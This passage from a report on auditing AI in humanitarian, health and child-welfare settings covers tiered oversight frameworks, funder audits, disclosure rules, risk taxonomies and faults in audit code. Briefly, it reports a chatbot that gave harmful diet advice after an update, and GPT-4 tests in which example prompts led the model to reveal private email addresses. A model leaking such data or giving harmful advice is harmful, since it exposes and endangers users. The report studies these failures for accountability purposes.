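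An agency first places its planned use of AI in one of three tiers, choosing the higher tier if in doubt. The first example in the table comes from the framework, and the other two apply the framework's definitions to systems described above.

| Tier | Effect on people | Example | Usual time needed | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | No direct influence on decisions about them | Translating a report for staff | 1 to 2 days | Short impact assessment and short Transparency Card |
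| 2, enhanced | Influences priorities or targeting, with human oversight | A hunger forecast that helps decide where to send food | 1 to 2 weeks | Full assessment, full card and technical checks |
| 3, high-risk | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | A chatbot that advises refugees | Varies | All of the above, design work with the community, and probably independent specialists |

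The project then has to pass a series of decision gates, at which the agency can stop it. An agency that wants a chatbot for refugees would first have to show that people need one and that a telephone line or more staff would not serve them better. At the second gate, it would review the design, the risks and what refugees said about them. At the third, after testing, someone outside the project team would have to approve the launch. The last gate recurs for as long as the chatbot runs. The agency must reassess a high-risk system at least every three months, as well as immediately after an incident or a change of model. Each time, it must decide whether to keep the system running, adjust it, demand a repair from the supplier, pause it or shut it down.

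The agency records all this on a Transparency Card, which covers the system's purpose, data, test results, risks, complaints procedure and the person responsible. It must publish the card before launch and tell the affected community about it through channels they already use. The agency must also state on the card what performance it considers acceptable, so that a later decline is visible.

Contracts with suppliers should include a right to audit. This lets the agency, or an outsider acting for it, inspect the system's documentation, logs, performance records and the origins of its training data, during the contract and for a set period afterwards. In the higher tiers, the contract should also set how often audits take place and allow the agency to share the findings with bodies that serve the whole sector. McElhinney and colleagues advise agencies to reject a supplier that refuses.

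These clauses address failures that have happened. A charity with the right to be told of changes in advance and to delay them might have stopped the update that led Tessa to give diet advice. Small agencies will have trouble getting such terms from a large technology company, so the framework suggests that they campaign together. The clauses also don't cover a worker who pastes a refugee's case history into a private ChatGPT account, because that worker has already accepted the company's standard terms.

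### What the framework leaves to the agencies

The framework calls for agencies to test their systems but "does not prescribe specific testing methodologies". Agencies are to follow their existing practices, check how the system performs for different groups and, in the higher tiers, involve affected communities. Companion tools add advice, such as testing in local languages. Each agency decides which measures to use and what result is good enough. The framework would have required the IRC to record Signpost's 77%, but the IRC would have decided whether that was enough.

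This undermines one of its main aims, to let donors and communities compare systems across agencies. If one agency reports the share of answers its moderators approved and another reports its supplier's accuracy figure, nobody can tell from the two cards which chatbot is safer, even though they have the same layout. A small set of compulsory measures for each kind of system would help more. For instance, agencies could be required to report how often each refugee chatbot gives dangerous answers in each language.

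McElhinney and colleagues argue that SAFE AI is not self-assessment, because outsiders wrote the criteria and agencies must produce evidence that others could inspect. But they also write that agencies now "monitor themselves, sign off their own deployments" and decide whether to carry on. SAFE AI is therefore a first-party audit, although keeping the project team out of the final approval is a sensible safeguard. The framework provides for an independent audit body only in a second phase, which still needs investment.

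The first phase is still useful because an outside auditor who arrives in two years will need the test results, logs and contracts that agencies are supposed to start collecting now. Denmark's benefits agency has shown what happens when nobody keeps these records. The framework also lists conditions under which an agency should refuse AI, such as when people have no way to challenge a harmful result. Applied strictly, that condition would rule out much of what agencies are doing today.

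### Should funders require audits?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding, since most poor countries have no regulator that could demand it. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million spent each year on AI for development, and they know of none that has such a rule. They propose more extensive evaluation for systems with more power over people, paid for from the project's budget, with publication agreed in the contract before anyone knows the results. McElhinney and colleagues also want donors to attach conditions on AI to their funding, including what they give to pooled funds that pass money on to local groups. Those pooled funds currently have no such conditions.

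There is some evidence that such pressure works. In 2005, medical journals began to refuse papers on trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and registrations tripled within two years. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials in the United States, in which the share with positive results fell from 57% to 8% once registration became mandatory. The rise in registrations shows that people comply quickly when a gatekeeper controls something they need, but registering a trial means filling in a form, which costs far less than an audit.

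The proposal would benefit Eticas, which sells audits through its commercial arm, as the paper discloses. Galdon Clavell is also president of an international association of algorithmic auditors, and the promoters of SAFE AI are asking for money to build the audit body they recommend. These interests are a reason to be careful with their assurances that audits are cheap, though they don't make the argument wrong. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe their own projects as small and inexpensive but give no prices. They attribute the low cost partly to their experience from several hundred earlier audits and assessments, which a new local auditor would not have.

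The cost of audits would fall most heavily on small agencies. If an audit cost $30,000, it would take 0.6% of a $5 million grant but 30% of a $100,000 one. A local group might give up a useful tool or not mention that it uses AI. Large agencies might then be the only ones able to afford approved systems, although local groups are often closest to the people in need. After a 25% fall in aid, money for auditors may also come out of the budget for food and medicine.

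Funders' audits are not fully independent either, because funders have some interest in finding that a system they paid for works. The publication clause is therefore as important as the audit, as the unpublished report on the child-welfare model showed.

Funders should require audits, but only of systems that directly affect people's access to aid, protection or information, and should pay for those audits on top of the grant. Many agencies use the same few commercial products, so one thorough audit of a product could serve every agency that uses it. Each agency would then need only a local test. If fluent speakers judged 200 answers in a local language and 77% passed, the true pass rate would probably be within about six percentage points of that, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem.

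Companies that support aid projects with their own products should meet the same condition. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that offers grants, technical support and free use of Anthropic's models for health and education in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the money but worry that many services will come to depend on one company's model and on tests that the company designed. They suggest the partners pay for independent evaluations and for test questions that agencies could also use with a competitor's model.

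## 2021 to 2026: How findings become risk categories, tests and revised rules

An audit of one agency's chatbot helps other agencies only if they learn what the auditor found. They may learn it from a new rule, a public record of failures or a test they can repeat. By 2026 all three existed, but they often left out the most useful details of the original findings.

### Which audits changed a rule

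A rule that follows an audit may have had other causes. A statement from the rule-maker, or a recommendation that it accepted, is better evidence that the audit influenced the rule. Some of the clearest cases involve auditors with legal powers. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores for AI scribes after the province's auditor general recommended them, and Victoria's information commissioner ordered a department to block ChatGPT for its child-protection staff.

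The *Gender Shades* researchers had no such powers, but their study seems to have influenced what the US standards agency NIST measures. In December 2019, NIST published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms, with results by sex, age and race or country of birth. NIST wrote that the best-known studies of bias had tested software that labels faces as male or female, and that it wanted to measure similar effects in software that identifies people. It found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The tests gave buyers better information but did not limit what anyone could sell.

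### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

Hospital studies may have influenced an American rule on predictive tools, but the timing is weak evidence that they did. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model in 2021 complained that developers kept performance figures in confidential documents that no outside expert had reviewed, Fierce Healthcare reported. In December 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finalised a rule that addressed this complaint. However, HHS (2023) gave broad aims for the rule, such as helping clinicians judge whether an algorithm is fair, valid and safe, and many other studies and campaigns had the same aims.

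The rule applied to certified health-record software, which supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals. Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft, according to Becker's Hospital Review. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 developers had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool. These included who had paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

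Hospitals might have learned from such a label that Epic's first sepsis model was trained on billing codes. But the label would probably also have given Epic's own AUC, and a buyer would still have needed an independent test to learn that the model might do much worse.

The AI disclosure duty will end on 28 December 2026, after less than two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised the repeal in October. ONC's proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still repeals the AI disclosure requirements.

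ONC argued mainly that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients. It also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal rules against discrimination. The department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, so that figure doesn't show what the AI labels cost.

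The argument about clinicians is weak because hospitals' purchasing and safety teams were more important readers of the labels. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed removing the labels, and some pointed out that these teams use them. A purchasing team may read a label only once, but its decision affects every patient the tool later scores. The FDA does not review many of these tools, so the discrimination rules are the only minimum federal standard left for them.

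Hospitals should save copies of the existing labels before the duty ends. They can still demand the same information in their contracts, but small hospitals will find this harder because they have less power to negotiate with a large supplier.

Even a complete label cannot show how staff use a tool, but records from Medicare's approval pilot reveal more. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This is some evidence that they did not simply accept its output, but nobody has established whether the remaining refusals were right.

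### The Dutch algorithm register

The Dutch government opened a national register of its algorithms in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the cabinet. The scandal probably increased the pressure for a register, but Amsterdam had already started its own in 2020, before the cabinet fell.

The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model, gives the system's purpose, its data sources, a contact address, the impact assessments and the steps at which staff check its output. A journalist could use the entry to decide which documents to request. But the start date is blank, and the entry leaves out the results of the pilot.

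A register therefore lets people outside an agency find out which systems it uses. To let them compare how well the systems perform, the government could require agencies to add test results and to update an entry when they stop using a system.

### Why missed patients rarely become incidents

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The Michigan findings on Epic's sepsis model are in the database as Incident 123, with the Fierce Healthcare article attached as Report 3013.

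In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework to make such records more consistent. Its 29 criteria cover what happened, who was harmed and how severely, the sector, and the AI system's data, model and task. If countries collect the same details, they can compare their records and look for patterns.

Both approaches depend on somebody noticing a harm and connecting it to an AI system. That is fairly easy when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, because the advice is on the user's screen. It is much harder when an alarm doesn't go off, because the patient doesn't know the hospital has one, and the doctor sees a patient who became very ill, which is common in hospitals.

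Suppose a faulty alarm contributes to 1,000 deaths. If staff suspect the alarm in 5% of these cases, and one suspicion in ten becomes public, the database could receive at most five of the deaths. At Michigan, the model missed about 1,710 sepsis cases in ten months. The database counts them as one incident, which it includes only because researchers compared the alerts with patients' records and the press covered the result.

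The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to which systems do the most harm. A hospital with no reported incidents may have a good alarm, or it may never have checked the patients for whom the alarm didn't go off.

### How MIT combined 65 lists of risks

Risk taxonomies can include failures that nobody has reported, because they list what could go wrong as well as what has. There are now so many taxonomies that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compiled a list of them in *The AI Risk Repository*. They searched academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, and used a machine-learning tool to rank the results so that they could read the most promising ones first. They already knew of four important papers, and the tool ranked one of these thousands of places down. They switched to another ranking model, which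 found the paper almost immediately.

The researchers also followed references and asked experts for suggestions. They began with 43 documents, and by March 2025 they had extracted 1,612 risks from 65 documents. They recorded each risk as its source presented it, then adapted two existing classifications until they could classify all the risks.

The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy classifies risks by the kind of problem. Its seven domains, which include discrimination, privacy and system failures, have 24 subdomains in total.

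The repository is a good checklist for an auditor who doesn't want to overlook a type of risk. Its percentages measure how often writers list a risk, not how often auditors find it. Unequal performance across groups accounts for 1% of the listed risks and AI pursuing its own goals for 7%, but the auditors described so far found unequal performance far more often.

Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents that covered only one sector or one country, because they wanted general classifications. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it ruled out any detailed list of failures in child protection alone. A general list may include the same failures, though usually in less specific terms.

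### From a named risk to a grade

Auditors need more than a risk category to know what to test. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, count at least 74 AI risk taxonomies and criticize almost all for only listing risks. Their own has 70 active subcategories in ten categories. They split a risk if auditors would need two different methods to assess it, and merge two risks that auditors would always test together.

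They also separate a risk from its mechanisms, the ways it occurs. Each mechanism needs its own test. For example, a model can leak personal data by revealing something a user entered earlier (disclosure) or by repeating something from its training data (memorisation).

Galdon Clavell and colleagues demonstrate the whole process on the disclosure of private information. They graded published results for GPT-4-0314, a March 2023 version of GPT-4, rather than running a new test. The model is several generations old, so the results don't show how current models behave. The original testers had put email addresses into the model's input and measured how often it revealed them. In some tests, they first showed it examples of a model giving out private information.

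| Examples shown first | Addresses revealed | Severity, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

Eticas uses fixed thresholds to convert each rate into a severity. The highest severity determines the grade, on a scale from A to E, so the model gets an E. Eticas also labels the failure "systemic" because two of the three tests reached a severity of at least 3. Averaging the three rates, to get 45%, would have hidden both the model's near-total failure with three examples and its good behaviour with none.

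The thresholds are stricter for memorisation. Severity 5 starts when the model reveals 30% of the data, compared with 60% for disclosure, because users who enter personal data have some idea that they are exposing it, while people whose data were in the training set may have none. Galdon Clavell and colleagues add that a single leak may deserve a higher severity in a regulated setting. If a clinic's chatbot reveals one patient's HIV status, the harm is serious even if the average leak rate is low.

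The grade depends on how hard the auditor tries, which is the method's weakness. If the testers had stopped after the version without examples, the model's severity would have been 1. Two auditors who use the same category can therefore give the same model very different grades unless they also use the same tests.

Eticas describes its thresholds as a first attempt and has published them in full only for this example. It keeps the others private as part of its auditing method, so a hospital that receives a grade for another risk can't work out what failure rate led to it. This fits poorly with Eticas's argument that publication makes audits matter.

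### Filing the child-welfare findings

These categories can be tried out on the four main findings of Eticas's audit of the Latin American child-welfare model. The classification below is this report's own.

| Finding | MIT domain taxonomy | MIT causal taxonomy | Eticas category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicted separation from the family instead of harm | Lack of capability or robustness | Human, unintentional, before deployment | Reliability |
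| An AUC of 0.94 hid a detection rate of 73% | Overreliance and unsafe use | Human, unintentional, after deployment | Transparency and explainability |
| Predictions still differed for indigenous children after developers left out indigenous status | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Bias and fairness |
| The system scored 16- and 17-year-olds, whom developers had left out of the training data | Lack of capability or robustness | Human, unintentional, after deployment | Reliability |

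The finding about indigenous children fits best. It would not belong in MIT's separate subdomain for unequal performance, because the auditors compared predictions rather than error rates.

The wrong target and the untested age group are in the same categories, although auditors need different tests to find them. The two failures belong in different subcategories under Eticas's own principle.

The causal taxonomy fits even less well. The developers chose the target deliberately but presumably did not intend the consequences, so the choice could count as intentional or unintentional. Scoring the older teenagers became a failure only because of two decisions, one before deployment and one after it.

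The most serious omission from the risk category is the condition under which the system fails. Another agency reading "Lack of capability or robustness" wouldn't know to check whether its model scores teenagers without having been trained on data about them. A more useful record would describe that condition, the test that exposed the failure and the repair.

### Similar mistakes in Denmark

Such a record would be useful because other child-protection agencies have made similar mistakes. Danish social workers must assess every report of concern about a child within 24 hours. Researchers built a tool called Decision Support to help them, and two municipalities tried it on 208 cases in 2018 and 2019.

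For *Failing Our Youngest* (2024), Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara obtained the tool's formula through a freedom of information request, but not the data or code. The formula uses nine variables to produce a score from 1 to 10. The auditors entered details of imaginary children and compared the results.

| Imaginary child | Score |
|---|---|
| 17 years old, no reports of concern | 8 |
| 1 year old, one report of physical or sexual abuse | 8 |
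| 12 years old, one report, for example about skipping school | 7 |
| Newborn, one report of parents' substance abuse | 6 |

According to the formula, one recent report raises a child's risk about as much as being four years older. Social workers use the tool only after receiving a report, but the formula does not always count that report. In the trial, a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect scored 1, which is possible only if the formula left out the new report. A 17-year-old with a first, less serious report could therefore have scored 8.

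One social worker had given a two-year-old a score of 9 and did not change it. Another gave a 4 to a 16-year-old reported for a crime, then raised it to 8 after seeing the tool's score of 10. Overall, social workers changed their scores in 21% of cases.

As in Latin America, the developers had to choose a substitute for harm. They counted a child as maltreated if, within six months, the authorities placed the child outside the home, received another serious report or started a preventive measure, which can include practical help for the family. More reports and placements involve older children, partly because small children often can't tell anyone about abuse. The model could therefore predict its target well and still underestimate the danger to a baby.

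This is another reason to record causes as well as categories. If someone recorded the problem only as age discrimination, the obvious repair would be to remove age from the formula, but the target would still leave out small children whose abuse nobody had reported.

Some of the audit's technical criticisms are less convincing. The developers standardised the data before setting aside cases for testing, which lets information leak from the test cases into training. But with about 120,000 reports, leaving out the test cases would hardly have changed the averages. Hansen and colleagues also estimated that about 70% of the training cases counted as maltreatment, but the formula implies about 12%. When every input in a linear model is measured from its average, the constant term equals the average outcome, and here the constant is 0.1175. Neither point affects the results for the imaginary children.

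The developers declined to share their code or their evaluation of the tool. They have since built a new version and reported an AUC of about 0.84 for it. Further trials were already on hold when the audit appeared because legal experts doubted that testing the tool on real cases was lawful, so the pause is not evidence that the audit changed policy.

### When the audit itself is faulty

Hansen and colleagues could calculate each score directly from the formula. Auditors of larger models usually rely on software to change the test cases, submit them and read the answers. If a change never reaches the model, the answer stays the same and the model looks unbiased.

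Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found this fault in their own code. They were using two small open models to check whether five common safety tests measure what they are supposed to. They edited the layout, wording or meaning of each question. If a test works, its score should usually stay stable when only the layout changes, and in some tests it should move when the meaning changes.

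In two of the tests, the model received none of the edits to the answer labels. The researchers had fixed one part of the code, but a separate file, which they had not updated, generated the model's questions. Anyone who saw only the results would have concluded that the model was perfectly stable.

They describe four other types of fault:

- **Unreadable answers.** In one case, the software could read only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong. Changing the layout then changed how many answers it could read.
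- **Wrong scoring.** One model scored 0.99 on a test of stereotypes, which looked like near-perfect fairness. The code had counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the model had almost always preferred the stereotype.
- **Wrong uncertainty.** An older version of the code treated each question and its edited copy as unrelated, which made the margin of error unreliable.
- **Wrong interpretation.** One model's answers didn't change when the researchers changed people's demographic details. That could mean that the model was fair or that the test did not work.

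The researchers introduced one of the scoring faults while fixing another problem. The new code searched for two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so the code used a default answer, which made the edits seem to have no effect. The researchers noticed the fault only when they inspected the raw scores.

They propose six checks before anyone relies on an audit of this kind.

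| Check | What the auditor has to confirm |
|---|---|
| G1 | Fewer than 20% of edits fail to reach the model, and the software can read at least 95% of answers |
| G2 | The model does clearly better on the original questions than a trivial strategy such as guessing |
| G3 | Edits to layout or wording change the score enough to make a meaningful comparison with edits to meaning |
| G4 | The margin of error keeps each question together with its edited copies |
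| G5 | The report states whether the right answer should change when the meaning changes |
| G6 | After every repair, someone inspects the raw scores and adds a test that would catch the old fault |

None of the ten combinations of model and test passed all six checks, but none could have, because the researchers had not yet put G5 and G6 into practice. The study used only 200 questions from each test and a single random seed, and none of the tests concerned medical or welfare systems. It shows that these faults can happen, but not how common they are.

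The risk still applies to audits of scores for patients and claimants. An auditor might change a patient's sex in one table of a hospital's records while the model reads it from another. The scores before and after the change would match, and the auditor would wrongly report that sex made no difference. Saving the exact input the model received for each test case would expose this mistake.

Li and colleagues also want auditors to publish a log of the faults they found in their own work, with the wrong result, the fix and the corrected result. Such a log may make an audit look less competent, but it lets readers see what the auditors checked. Three years after ProPublica published its COMPAS data, Barenstein used the data to find an error in the two-year samples.
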